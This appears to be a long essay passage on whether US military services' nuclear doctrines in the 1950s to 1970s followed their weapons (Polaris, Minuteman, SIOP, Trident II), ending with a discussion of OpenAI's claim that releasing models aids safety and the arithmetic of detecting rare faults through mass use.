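Destroying a silo takes several missiles. If one missile has an even chance of surviving, working and destroying its silo, planners need four to be 90 percent sure. The low and high estimates for 1967 differ by 700 silos, and targeting those would take 2,800 more American missiles. McNamara put the five-year cost of a Minuteman at $5.5 million, so they would cost about $15 billion. The Soviets would have bought only 700 missiles, and an enemy can keep adding silos for longer than its opponent can keep adding enough missiles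 to destroy them.

The Air Force's requests grew much as this arithmetic implies. In December 1960 it wanted over 800 Minuteman missiles by fiscal 1964. By September 1961 it wanted 300 on trains, plus a force in fixed silos that would grow from 1,200 by 1965 to 1,700 by 1966 and 2,300 by 1967, when the planning period ended.

### Who would command Polaris, and who would choose the targets?

In 1959 General Thomas Power, the commander of SAC, proposed a single strategic command that would include the Polaris submarines, arguing that one commander could coordinate the strikes better. Burke replied that a single commander could delay retaliation, and that the country should disperse authority for the same reason it dispersed weapons. As Burr recounts, someone told a Washington newspaper that the Air Force would "have to walk over a prostrate Arleigh Burke" to get the boats. Burke won, and the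 first of the submarines went to the admiral who ran the Atlantic Command.

The Air Force then changed what it was asking for. Glenn Kent, one of its planners, had advised his superiors to drop the claim to the submarines because it would only provoke the other services. Kent wrote in *Thinking About America's Defense* that the important thing was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, one war plan covering every service's nuclear weapons. A joint staff would write it at SAC's headquarters in Omaha, with SAC's commander in charge and an admiral as his deputy. The Air Force could let the Navy keep its submarines as long as SAC's commander directed the staff that chose their targets.

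Thomas Gates, Eisenhower's last Secretary of Defense, proposed an arrangement of this kind in August 1960. He warned the White House in *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster* that Burke was coming to protest. Burke argued his case to the President for two hours. Burke's own record, printed by the Office of the Historian as *Draft Memorandum for the Record*, shows that Eisenhower broadly sided with Gates but agreed to see the plan before making a final decision.

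Burke thought that putting naval officers in Omaha would change nothing, and compared them to a bug encased in plastic. Gates assured him that the target list would be small, and suggested that in two years the Navy might want to give him a medal, but Burke expected a big list. In *Memorandum for the Record*, Burke wrote that he was afraid SAC would end up with a budget no one else could review. His fear was shrewd, because whoever wrote the target list could use it to argue for how many weapons the country needed.

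The first plan, SIOP-62, was ready in December. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004) gives its size. If the United States struck first on warning of an attack, it would send over 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. If it retaliated with only the forces on high alert, it would send 1,706 weapons against 725 targets. The targets included at least 130 cities.

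That is about three weapons per target in the larger attack. Planners required a high chance of severe damage, allowed for weapons that would fail or be shot down, and added more until they reached the required chance. A city the size of Nagasaki would get three 80-kiloton weapons, with a combined yield about eleven times that of the bomb that had destroyed Nagasaki. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) puts the Chinese dead at another 104 million. The commandant of the Marine Corps complained that the plan treated every Communist country alike, whether or not it had entered the war.

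Burke had been right about the list. SIOP-62 gave priority to military targets, as the Air Force wanted, but it fell far short of RAND's idea of sparing cities. It was also bigger than many outside SAC thought sensible. Eisenhower reportedly said that it frightened the devil out of him, and Army commanders worried about fallout on their own troops. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr 2007) quotes an Admiral Roy Johnson, very probably the officer who had circulated the Navy's first paper on finite deterrence and became deputy director of the Omaha staff in 1961. Johnson was not a neutral witness, but he had watched the planners at work. Looking back, he said that overkill had "built up the prestige of SAC" and created a need for more forces and a larger budget.

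### Two briefings in one winter

WSEG finished its report WSEG-50 on 27 December 1960, and *Memorandum from Col. Chapla to Bundy, March 3* (Chapla, 1961) later summarised it for the White House. The group tested counterforce under generous assumptions, in which the United States struck first, knew the location of about 90 percent of fixed Soviet missile sites and could destroy them. Even then, more than three-quarters of Americans would die without shelters or missile defences. The toll would be lower only if the Soviets failed to build mobile missiles or missiles they could launch on warning, and they had the technology to build both.

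This finding seriously weakens Burchinal's argument. If even a well-informed first strike leaves most Americans dead, a large counterforce arsenal does not free a president to defend West Germany.

According to Burr, the group also faulted minimum deterrence, because the threat behind it was not credible enough. The summary describes a problem that went beyond minimum deterrence. Each side would soon have a retaliatory force that the other could not destroy, and NATO allies were already starting to doubt that the United States would use its own on their behalf. More missiles would not remove those doubts, because the stalemate caused them. WSEG recommended stronger conventional forces, much as the Navy had in 1957. It also thought that cheaper forces than the services planned could retaliate effectively against threats far larger than any in intelligence forecasts. WSEG's recommendations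 were therefore closer to the Navy's position than to the Air Force's.

Members of the team briefed McNamara on 26 January 1961, less than a week after he took office, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The briefing impressed him greatly, and Burr suspects it was more favorable to the Navy's idea than the team's written report. RAND's briefing on counterforce a few days later influenced McNamara more, probably because it offered him something to do other than kill everyone if deterrence failed. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and the President's Science Advisory Committee preferred finite deterrence but had much less influence than McNamara.

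### McNamara's decision

In his September 1961 memorandum, McNamara rejected both minimum deterrence and a full first-strike capability, which he called extremes. He rejected minimum deterrence for the reasons RAND and Burchinal had given. War might start by accident, in which case the ability to hit Soviet forces would limit the damage, and a force good only for destroying cities would do little to deter an attack on allies. He thought a full first-strike capability was almost certainly impossible, since the Soviets could defeat it cheaply with submarines and dispersed silos. He added that seeking it would provoke an arms race and use up money that conventional forces needed.

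He wanted to be able to absorb an attack, strike back at bomber bases and missile sites, and keep a protected reserve that could destroy Soviet cities later. Polaris was "ideal for counter-city retaliation", so the Navy's missile had an important role in a strategy based on the Air Force's ideas.

McNamara was not quite fair to the Navy when he defined minimum deterrence as having no capability to attack Soviet forces at all. Burke's target list had included airfields, and Burr calls McNamara's definition a sort of straw man.

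LeMay (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, criticized McNamara from the other side. Curtis LeMay, by then the Air Force's Chief of Staff, had seen an earlier draft and complained that McNamara rejected minimum deterrence in words but recommended forces that largely contradicted that position. McNamara wanted to be able to respond with nuclear weapons to an attack on allies, but saw no prospect of disarming the Soviets with a first strike. LeMay answered that "a force capable of either will be capable of both". His logic is hard to fault, because if a disarming strike was impossible, as McNamara said, then McNamara's second reason for rejecting the Navy's doctrine was weak. LeMay concluded that the country should build the larger force, but the same logic could equally support Burke's smaller one.

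McNamara's case against the larger force rested on calculation. The Air Force's and Navy's own proposals would have cost about $10 billion more than his over five years, and he compared what each force could destroy in 1967 after a Soviet surprise attack:

| Share of target destroyed | McNamara's force, middle case | Services' force, middle case | McNamara's force, worst case | Services' force, worst case |
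|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry in cities | 79% | 79% | 68% | 68% |
| Bomber bases | 94% | 99% | 81% | 99% |
| Unhardened ICBM sites | 82% | 97% | 43% | 97% |
| Hardened ICBM silos | 7% | 25% | 1% | 5% |

McNamara concluded that the extra money bought very little. That is plainly true for cities. In *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21*, Smith told Kennedy's military adviser that it was less true for military targets, and the table supports him. If things went badly, the larger force would destroy more than twice as many unhardened missile sites as the smaller one. Neither force did well against hardened silos, which the Soviets would logically build next. McNamara's own figures suggest that counterforce would remain useful for a few more years.

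During the Berlin crisis that same month, the White House aide Carl Kaysen proposed an alternative to SIOP-62. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) describes it as a small, well-coordinated surprise attack on the Soviet weapons that could reach America. The proposal shows how easily planning to limit a nuclear war led to planning a first strike. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs also recommended keeping a coercive strategy available "under pre-emptive circumstances", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

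The revised war plan, SIOP-63, took effect that August with five attack options, some of which avoided cities. According to Burr, it still assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow. The planners in Omaha doubted that the Soviets would spare American cities in return, and noted that the communications needed for selective strikes would probably not survive.

### Argument or bargaining?

By the mid-1960s the United States had settled on 41 Polaris submarines, with 656 missiles, and 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Navy had lost the argument over doctrine but got 91 percent of the 45 submarines it had asked for. The Air Force had asked for 2,600 Minuteman missiles, some of them on trains, and got 38 percent, though it still had the larger missile force, the bombers and control of the war plan.

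Burr calls the 1,000 Minuteman missiles a compromise with the Air Force, and there was certainly plenty of bargaining. Smith told his general that the services' opening requests were "optimistically stated for negotiating purposes". He also noticed that McNamara had compared his force with those opening requests and ignored the lower figures on which the Chiefs had since agreed. These are some of the recommendations for purchases in the fiscal 1963 round, from McNamara's memorandum:

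| Weapon | Army | Navy | Air Force | Joint Chiefs' agreed figure | McNamara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman in silos | 100 | 100 | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Polaris missiles | 96 | 160 | 0 | 128 | 96 |
| Titan missiles | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| B-52 bombers | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 0 |

The Air Force wanted no new Polaris missiles and the Navy wanted no new bombers, but the Chiefs agreed to recommend some of everything. Their Polaris figure, 128, is exactly halfway between the Army's and the Navy's and doesn't follow from any theory of deterrence.

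McNamara's column is evidence against pure bargaining, because he refused most of what the Chiefs had agreed among themselves. If he had merely split the difference, his figures in these four rows would not have matched those of the Army, which owned none of the weapons. The match isn't perfect, since he also bought some Skybolt and rail-mobile missiles that the Army opposed. The Army also had its own reason to hold down spending on these weapons, because it wanted money left over for conventional forces.

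The events of 1964 are harder to reconcile with the idea that the decision was made by argument. In December, McNamara told President Johnson that an effective deterrent should be able to destroy a quarter of the Soviet population and more than two-thirds of Soviet industry, the standard he called assured destruction. According to Burr, McNamara calculated that 400 weapons would kill nearly 30 percent of the population and destroy almost three-quarters of industry, and that 800 would do only slightly more damage. He had earlier estimated that about two-thirds of the Polaris boats would be at sea, carrying roughly 440 missiles. The submarines alone therefore came close to meeting his standard, though the comparison is rough because Polaris warheads were fairly small.

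The planned force did not shrink when McNamara adopted a standard that 400 weapons could meet, as it should have if doctrine had set its size. In 1961, when he aimed to strike Soviet forces and spare cities, he planned for 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos by 1968. Three years later he was measuring the force by its ability to destroy cities, and the number was still 1,000. He could answer that he still wanted some ability to limit damage and had not proposed 400 as the size of the whole force. But he never showed why limiting damage took 1,000 Minuteman missiles rather than 600 or 1,500. Argument seems to have ruled out the largest requests, while politics and bargaining kept the force well above McNamara's own minimum.

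Kennedy had campaigned on a supposed missile gap in the Soviets' favour, which made a small force awkward for him to defend. Some Navy leaders had also stopped pressing for one. In early 1961 Rear Admiral George Miller proposed moving the country's nuclear striking forces out to sea. Senior admirals agreed with much of his reasoning, but two feared that others would find it "parochial". Another, Thomas Moorer, thought the Air Force "too entrenched" for such a shift in funding and recommended getting along with the other services.

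Limiting missiles did not limit warheads. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, which set out his plans for the fiscal 1968 budget, McNamara kept Minuteman at 1,000 missiles but proposed fitting 400 of them with several warheads each, which could strike separate targets. By 1986 he had changed his mind about the total. Burr notes that McNamara wrote that year that 500 warheads or fewer would be enough to deter, and that he had learned from a historian's work that the Navy had proposed such a plan in 1958 and 1959.

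## Did the services' doctrines follow their weapons?

Ten years before they quarrelled over Polaris, the two services held nearly opposite positions. The Air Force planned to bomb cities, and an admiral told Congress that this was wrong. Both services later changed their minds about targets, so CHANGE is the most revealing of the four tests. If doctrine follows weapons, each change should come after a new weapon.

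### How the services changed places

In the late 1940s, Air Force planners intended to drop the whole stock of atomic bombs at once on Soviet industry and cities, and they expected the Soviet Union to collapse. An early plan, Harrow, assigned 50 bombs to 20 cities. By December 1948 the Joint Chiefs had approved Trojan, which assigned 133 bombs to 70 cities.

Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie told the House Armed Services Committee in 1949 that strategic bombing was "morally wrong" and militarily unsound. The Navy wanted to use atomic weapons on submarine pens, ports, shipyards and the airfields that threatened its carriers, all of which it could reach. Its main nuclear missile in the early 1950s was Regulus, a pilotless aircraft that an operator could steer from a nearby plane. Regulus had a range of less than 500 miles, so it could hit a naval base but not Moscow. The Navy's doctrine therefore suited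 its weapons as well in 1949 as it did in 1959, although the targets were quite different.

A new weapon can be a legitimate reason to change a practical judgement, but it is harder to see how it could justify changing a moral one, because burning a city is no better when the missile comes from a submarine. Burke's later argument that counterforce would kill even more people partly reconciles the two positions. But Ofstie had objected to bombing cities at all, and by 1959 the Navy's leaders had dropped that objection.

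Polaris did not cause the Air Force's change. In a memorandum of 25 January 1957 that Burr reproduces, Admiral Libby wrote that SAC, like the Soviets, wanted to destroy "every known airfield and all known atomic facilities". The Defense Department had authorised Polaris only seven weeks earlier, and nobody had yet written down the Navy's doctrine. The Air Force must therefore have added these targets between the end of 1948 and the start of 1957, before it had a rival doctrine to answer.

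The most likely reason is the Soviet bomb, first tested in August 1949. In 1948 there was no Soviet nuclear force to attack. Once Soviet bombers could carry atomic weapons to America, destroying those bombers on the ground might save American cities. LeMay said that if he saw the Russians massing their planes, he would destroy them before they took off.

The Air Force's main weapon was the long-range bomber both before and after this change, so its weapon alone would not have predicted the new doctrine. Its interest in a bigger budget would have predicted the doctrine little better, because the Air Force wanted money in 1948 too. A longer target list did help to justify a larger force, and the Cato Institute (2013) reports that the Air Force's budget grew between 1954 and 1960, essentially at the expense of the Army and Navy. This interest may explain why the list kept growing, but the Soviet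 bomb better explains why military targets were added to it.

### From Jupiter to Polaris

The Navy was late to develop ballistic missiles, and many of its officers did not want them. Some thought it immoral to build a weapon for striking civilians. Naval aviators feared that the missiles would take money from aircraft carriers. The two bureaus that developed the Navy's airborne weapons thought the missiles too dangerous to keep on a ship, and had evidence from a 1949 test in which engineers set fire to a V-2, the German wartime rocket, on a mock-up of a ship's deck. The damage far exceeded the engineers' worst predictions.

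In February 1955 a panel under James Killian, an adviser to Eisenhower, recommended a missile with a range of about 1,500 miles and suggested that the services consider basing it on ships as well as land. Burke took over as Chief of Naval Operations that August and decided within a week to start work on such a missile. The Navy's bureaus then fought over who should run the programme. Burke bypassed them by creating the Special Projects Office under Rear Admiral William Raborn, an aviator, and gave him a letter that put his work ahead of every other Navy programme.

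Raborn had priority but no missile. Eisenhower would pay for only four ballistic missile programmes, and the Air Force and Army already had all four. The Air Force refused to share its intermediate-range missile, Thor. The Army was more willing to share its own missile, Jupiter, which needed support because it did much the same job as Thor. In December 1955 the Defense Department approved a joint Army and Navy programme to adapt Jupiter for use at sea.

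Raborn proposed to aim the naval Jupiter at targets of naval interest and at Soviet air defences, so that carrier aircraft could fly in unopposed. He chose this approach largely to win over the aviators. Burke described the missile in similar terms to a House committee in February 1956. The Navy's first doctrine for a ballistic missile was therefore a form of counterforce.

Jupiter was poorly suited to ships. Its supercooled liquid fuel was dangerous to handle at sea, and when Raborn's engineers switched to solid fuel, their design grew to about 160,000 pounds. Two discoveries in the summer of 1956 saved the programme. Edward Teller, the physicist known for the hydrogen bomb, told a Navy conference on anti-submarine warfare that much lighter warheads were coming. He complained that the Navy was designing a missile for 1965 around a warhead from 1956. At about the same time, two junior researchers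 at the Office of Naval Research found that adding aluminium made solid fuel far more powerful. With both improvements, the missile could weigh less than 30,000 pounds.

The Navy no longer needed the Army. In November, Raborn told the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, that a small solid-fuel missile would save about $500 million, and Wilson called this the "sexiest" of Raborn's slides. Two days later, the Navy voted with the Air Force against Jupiter in the Joint Chiefs. On 8 December, the Defense Department ordered the Navy to leave its joint programme with the Army and build Polaris. Burr records that the Army dismissed Polaris as "unproved" in 1958.

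### January 1957

Raborn presented Polaris to the National Security Council on 11 January 1957. He had four weeks to prepare and reused most of the case for Jupiter. He said Polaris would be smaller and lighter, and could "wipe out even a very hard target". To make it accurate enough, his office was considering a device that would correct its course by sighting on stars. He called Polaris a retaliatory weapon but said little about deterrence, whereas the men presenting the other missiles described them as deterrents. Polaris received a lower funding priority than any other long-range or intermediate-range missile.

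The following Tuesday, Burke approved a different account of what Polaris was for. It came from the Naval Warfare Analysis Group, whose civilian analysts worked for the Navy but had taken no part in Raborn's programme. They recommended that Polaris's mission "should be expressed as a deterrent capability". Its first targets would be Moscow, because the city's defences might stop other weapons, and a few other heavily defended cities. The analysts left most targets of naval interest to aircraft and cruise missiles.

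The analysts reached their view independently of the Council's reaction at Friday's meeting. Their paper included cost tables and calculations of how many aircraft the Soviets would need to hunt the submarines, so they can hardly have written it over a weekend. Burke may have adopted their view because of that reaction, as the timing suggests, although the memoranda on the missile's low priority date from February. In any case, the new account worked, and in May Wilson called Polaris "a more desirable weapons system" and gave it the highest priority.

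These dates also help show whether the doctrine or the inaccurate missile came first, which the Navy's later papers leave open. Raborn's engineers wrote the specifications in February and March 1957, after Burke's decision. They accepted a CEP of 4 miles and left out the star-sighting device, because a missile aimed at Moscow did not need it. So the Navy could accept an inaccurate missile because it had already chosen to target cities. But the missile's expected inaccuracy also influenced that choice, since the analysts wanted Polaris in service quickly and knew that high accuracy would take time.

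The plan was also modest. The analysts recommended six submarines by 1965, with two or three at sea and no more than ten missiles on each boat. They thought the question of how much damage would deter an enemy was "more political and psychological than military", and they saw no need to answer it yet because Polaris would be a small part of the country's nuclear force. In January 1957 the Navy had a deterrent mission but did not yet claim that a small force would be enough.

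By August 1959 the Navy wanted 45 submarines with 720 missiles, at least twelve times as many missiles as its earlier six-boat plan would have provided. Over the same period, it went from claiming that its submarines would make a useful contribution to claiming that they could deter the Soviet Union more or less alone. This is the best evidence that the Navy's doctrine followed its programme. Sputnik gave the Navy a legitimate reason to ask for more, because a country with long-range rockets could destroy SAC's bases without warning. But some of the ambition predated Sputnik. According to Burr, Libby told Burke seventeen days after Burke approved the six-boat plan that missile submarines could "supplant" SAC's capability "in substantial measure". Libby denied that he was "casting envious eyes on the SAC side of the fence".

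The moral objection had meanwhile disappeared from the analysts' work. In November 1957 they proposed a strategy they called torturing the opponent, in which submarines would fire slowly, perhaps over several weeks, and kill people as they came out of their shelters after each attack. They reasoned that the Soviet government would have to surrender because people "could not live out their life in shelters".

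Here are the Navy's positions up to 1959, with the people it most needed to persuade each time:

| Date | Weapon | Targets the Navy stressed | Whom it needed to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Carrier aircraft | Ports, naval bases, airfields | Congress |
| February 1956 | Jupiter, adapted for ships | Air defences and naval targets | Naval aviators and Congress |
| 11 January 1957 | Polaris, still on paper | Hard military targets | National Security Council |
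| 15 January 1957 | Polaris, still on paper | Moscow and other defended cities | National Security Council and Wilson |
| 1959 | Polaris, in testing | A finite list of cities and control centres | Eisenhower and his budget officials |

The weapon was the same on both dates in January 1957, but the targets were completely different, so no one could have predicted both positions just from what the Navy was building. It helps more to know whose approval the Navy needed. Pilots wanted a missile that helped carriers, so Raborn offered them one. Eisenhower's policy since 1953, massive retaliation, threatened an all-out nuclear attack in response to Soviet aggression, and Burke eventually offered a missile that fitted that policy.

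That doesn't make the change dishonest. In 1954 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told the Naval War College that atomic forces were now primary and all others secondary. Civilian leaders want a service to fit its weapons to national policy, and an officer who does this out of obedience looks like one who does it for the money. Finite deterrence is the more telling case, because the Navy kept arguing for it even though it went against the policy Eisenhower preferred.

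### Trident II and the return to military targets

Having built Polaris for cities, the Navy went on improving it for cities. For the third version, which entered service in 1964, engineers wanted the effect of a one-megaton warhead without the cost of designing a new one. They used three existing 200-kiloton warheads. The area that a blast wrecks grows with the two-thirds power of the yield, so the combined effect, measured in "equivalent megatons", is

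EMT = N × Y^(2/3)

where N is the number of warheads and Y is the yield of each in megatons. Three warheads of 0.2 megatons give 1.03, while a single warhead of 0.6 megatons gives only 0.71. Splitting the yield pays off against houses and factories spread over a wide area. It doesn't help against a silo.

In March 1974 the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, announced a doctrine of limited strikes on selected military targets and asked for more accurate missiles with higher yields. The office that built the Navy's missiles was working on Trident, the successor to Polaris, and in November it published a booklet to win support for a second version. The booklet emphasized range and how well the submarines could hide, and did not mention accuracy or yield. Congress refused to pay for the second version but allowed the Air Force to revive a large, accurate land-based missile that became the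 MX.

Schlesinger then pressed the Navy directly. In 1975 the Defense Department persuaded Congress to fund research on submarine missile accuracy. The Navy's office had estimated that this research would cost $1.5 billion, probably exaggerating on purpose. Schlesinger also met the office's director to discuss ways to improve guidance. The office finally concentrated on a better star-sighting device, partly because this would let submarines spend less time near the surface checking their position. In its next booklet, in 1977, the office promised "greater payload and improved accuracy", and Congress let the Navy start developing Trident II.

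The new missile, Trident II, had an expected CEP of about 0.06 nautical miles and carried eight 475-kiloton warheads. Under the silo formula used earlier, with lethal radii scaled from the Special Projects Office's 1961 figures, one Trident I warhead (100 kilotons, CEP of 0.25 miles) would have about one chance in three of destroying a silo built to the standard of that time. A Trident II warhead would be almost certain to destroy it. If stronger construction cut the lethal radius to a third, the chances would be about 5 percent for Trident I and 90 percent for Trident II.

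Spinardi (1990), in *Why the US Navy went for Hard-Target Counterforce in Trident II*, treats Trident II as a major step in the Navy's move to counterforce, which the missile's accuracy made possible. This looks like a clear case of doctrine following a weapon, because the Navy had said that silos were not worth attacking when its missiles could not destroy them, and it accepted the mission of attacking them once it had missiles that could.

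But that reading doesn't fit the order of events well. Schlesinger asked for the capability first, and the people who built the missile resisted. They also rejected a design without a third stage, which would have made room for at least two more warheads on each missile, or 48 more on a submarine carrying 24 missiles. They kept the third stage for its range, which gave the submarines more ocean to hide in. As late as 1990 they described the programme's purpose as preventing nuclear war and avoided the word "counterforce". Some of this was tact, because Congress had traditionally disliked counterforce. Tact is a weaker explanation for the design, which gave the Navy less of the capability Schlesinger wanted.

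A service that only wanted missions would also have been more eager than the Navy was. Naval Gazing (2023), a naval history blog, points out that the MX was in political and technical trouble and the Air Force eventually deployed only 50 of them. The future of accurate land-based missiles was in doubt for several years, which gave the Navy a chance to take over the Air Force's main argument for funding. The Navy's missile builders took up that argument slowly and under pressure. They had spent twenty years working on range and concealment, and they seem to have believed in what they knew how to do.

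### Dissenters and outsiders

Burke had to push Polaris through his own service even though the missile served the Navy's interest, so that interest did not decide what its officers thought. Officers also had different interests of their own, and the aviators' fear for their carriers was as self-interested as any argument for Polaris. The officers who objected on moral grounds are better evidence of independent judgement. Raborn was deeply religious and disliked the idea of burning cities. In June 1957, five months after Burke had overruled him, he was still describing Polaris as a way to clear a path for carrier aircraft.

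The Navy adopted the doctrine despite these objections. An organisation can adopt a convenient position that many of its members oppose, provided that its chief is determined and can choose who runs the programme. The officers' disagreement is therefore evidence of what they thought, but much weaker evidence of the official view.

The evidence on cost is mixed. In January 1957 the Naval Warfare Analysis Group estimated that the Navy's submarine missile would cost more than a land-based ICBM, at $1.07 million per missile per year against $0.8 million. The analysts thought their data too rough for the difference to matter, but they stated plainly that the ICBM was cheaper to buy. Four years later the Special Projects Office was settling nearly every uncertainty in favour of Polaris. This contrast probably arose partly because the analysts were advising naval officers about a small programme,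 while the office was competing with Minuteman for money.

Even the candid analysts did not want the Navy to pay for its own doctrine. They advised against expanding the submarine force unless the extra money came from "competing thermonuclear delivery systems", which mostly meant the Air Force's. Otherwise, they warned, the Navy would lose other, irreplaceable missions. So the Navy was willing to save the country money, but wanted the savings to come from bombers and land-based missiles. The Air Force also favored its own weapons. In 1961 it called for no new Polaris missiles while its own requests kept growing.

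Senior admirals did not take up Miller's 1961 plan to move the nuclear striking force out to sea, but this is weak evidence that they had put the Navy's interest aside. They agreed with much of the plan, but worried about looking parochial and about taking on the Air Force in a fight they expected to lose. Moorer did grant, according to Burr, that the other services made "a significant contribution".

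Support from outside the Navy is better evidence that the doctrine had merit than the Navy's own support. Gerard Smith sent his paper to Dulles on 20 January 1959, six weeks before Burke's memorandum on finite deterrence. He objected to counterforce for much the same reasons as Burke, and he too wanted a force that would let a president wait when a warning was ambiguous. Smith also thought a smaller nuclear force would save enough money to pay for stronger conventional forces.

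But Smith did not mention Polaris. He and Dulles had been looking for an alternative to massive retaliation because they thought fewer and fewer people believed the threat. Smith therefore started from a diplomatic problem and proposed a force that resembled the Navy's, though he may have already heard the Navy's ideas. The Pentagon strongly resisted his proposals, and Eisenhower did not want the changes either.

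Wiesner and the President's Science Advisory Committee, who also favoured finite deterrence, are probably better evidence because they understood the technology and belonged to neither service. But McNamara had no weapon to promote either. He heard the case for each doctrine within a few days in early 1961 and took most of his strategy from RAND, despite the findings of WSEG-50. The OUTSIDERS test therefore gives both doctrines some support. Neither was merely a way to promote a service's weapons, because each could persuade capable people who had nothing to gain from it.

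### What two statistical studies found

Political scientists have argued about the bureaucratic politics approach ever since Allison proposed it. Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that a president chooses his advisers and decides which of them to hear, so their agencies' interests matter only as much as he allows. Robert Art made a similar criticism the next year, but he expected officials to get their way on "bread and butter issues" that affect an agency's survival and that neither the president nor Congress cares much about. Allison had conceded that the theory was hard to use for prediction because an observer would need to know so much about each player.

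Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter*, looked for the theory's effect in the US Navy, where it should have been easiest to find. The Navy has three rival branches, for aviators, surface sailors and submariners, and its chief has great influence over what it buys. If position determines policy, an aviator in charge should buy more aircraft and a submariner more submarines. Many naval officers believed this. Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer who became chief in 1970, said he had corrected an overemphasis on aviation under his three predecessors.

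Rhodes used the Navy's procurement budgets for fiscal years 1956 to 1988 to test whether the chief's branch predicted the share spent on aircraft, allowing for wars and any long-term trend. He found that it did not, and the only significant result was a gradual decline in aircraft's share under chiefs from every branch. Zumwalt spent 34.5 percent on aircraft, against an average of 35.5 percent under his three predecessors, which is well within the normal variation. His immediate predecessor, the aviator Moorer, spent only 31.6 percent.

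Two further tests gave similar results. One used the tonnage of new ships from 1953 to 1988 and showed no sign that submariners favoured submarines. The other used changes in the fleet's make-up from 1950 to 1986. Rhodes concluded that officers' ideas about naval war explained the fleet better than their interests did. He emphasised the picture of great battle fleets they had inherited from Alfred Thayer Mahan, a late nineteenth-century naval writer.

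This is a serious result because Rhodes asked almost the same question that defines tracking, which is whether knowing someone's interest lets one predict what happens. But the 33 years of budgets cover only about ten chiefs, and the evidence about submariners comes from just a few years because no submariner held the post between 1947 and 1982. The tests could therefore miss a modest effect. The three branches may also have bargained for stable budget shares that no chief could easily change, which would be a different kind of bureaucratic politics.

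The study also offers little evidence about Polaris. It compares branches within the Navy, whereas the dispute of the 1950s was between the Navy and the Air Force. Rhodes deliberately left missile submarines out of the test of fleet composition because the president and Congress decided how many the country needed. By Art's reasoning, Polaris was also a poor example of officials getting their way, since it had the attention of two presidents.

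Schub (2022), in *Informing the Leader*, examined what officials told presidents in private. He collected 5,404 statements by 176 people from records of 61 crises under presidents from Eisenhower to Carter. A computer program trained on 475 hand-sorted passages classified the material as mainly about political matters, such as whether an enemy government had public support, or military ones, such as where its forces were. Schub measured uncertainty by counting words like "possibility" and "unpredictable".

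An adviser's post did predict what he talked about. State Department officials gave more political information than officials from other agencies and expressed about 12 percent more uncertainty, with a margin of error of 11. Schub thinks they were less certain mostly because political facts are harder to observe. Before the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, for example, Defense officials were sure that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the island, while a State official warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were uncertain.

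An adviser's post did not predict which policy he or she recommended. Schub compared the civilian leaders of the State and Defense departments by hand and found no real difference in nearly half the crises. Defense took the more aggressive position in 30 percent and State in 25 percent. Individual advisers also changed their positions. William Rogers, Nixon's Secretary of State, opposed bombing Cambodia in 1969, while Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, approved. Three years later, Rogers accepted the use of B-52s against industrial areas of Hanoi and Haiphong, and Laird objected.

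The finding on policy is weaker than it sounds. The percentages amount to roughly 18 crises against 15. With only 33 disagreements, Defense would have had to be the more aggressive in about 23 before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the test could easily have missed a moderate bias. Schub also left uniformed officers, whose careers depend most on a service, out of this comparison. He concedes that posts may predict policy better outside crises, when presidents pay less attention and the rewards for an agency are clearer.

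The finding on information is more useful for understanding the services. It fits the explanation that people favour a technology because they know it best. The Navy's missile builders kept discussing range and concealment after Schlesinger asked for accuracy, much as State Department officials kept returning to politics. Someone who hears from only one service may therefore get a distorted picture even if everything its officers say is true, because they will talk mostly about the problems their own weapon solves.

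Neither study tests what an organisation says in public about its own weapon. Rhodes measured how one service divided its money, and Schub measured private advice to a president who could dismiss the adviser. An organisation writes public doctrine for outsiders whose money or consent it needs, and it has time to choose its arguments. The safety philosophies of AI labs are statements of this kind. A proper statistical test would need dated statements from many organisations and a record of what each was trying to sell at the time, but the Pentagon of the 1950s had only three services that wanted nuclear missiles.

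## Why does OpenAI say that releasing models makes them safer, and does the view suit its business?

*How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in early 2025, says the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most mental work as well as a person, to arrive in a single jump. In that case, developers would learn little about the dangerous system from today's models, and could best prepare by treating weak models with more caution than they needed. OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. Each model should then resemble the next, so developers can learn to make the next one safe by watching what people do with the current one. In such a world, the company writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

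OpenAI also says that releasing models early gives people the benefits sooner and gives society time to adapt. The point about adapting is serious, because a lab that improved its models in private for three years would present the public with three years of change at once. The newsletter writer thezvi answers in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the release of ChatGPT also set off a race, drawing money and attention into AI. Releases may therefore shorten the time society has to adapt.

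### What mass use can find

OpenAI's best evidence comes from its first commercial product, an interface that gave outside developers access to GPT-3 from June 2020. Its researchers had worried most about political disinformation, and they limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse the model. Some had purposes that OpenAI had not predicted or had not expected to be common, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. A pilot study showed that the length limit had made little difference.

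Arithmetic also favours mass use. If a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI compared it with its predecessor on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). If a fault appeared once in a million conversations, a test of that size would have about a 5 percent chance of showing it even once. OpenAI has about 1.2 billion weekly users, as 孙 reports in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (2026). If each had one conversation a week, the fault would appear about 1,200 times a week.

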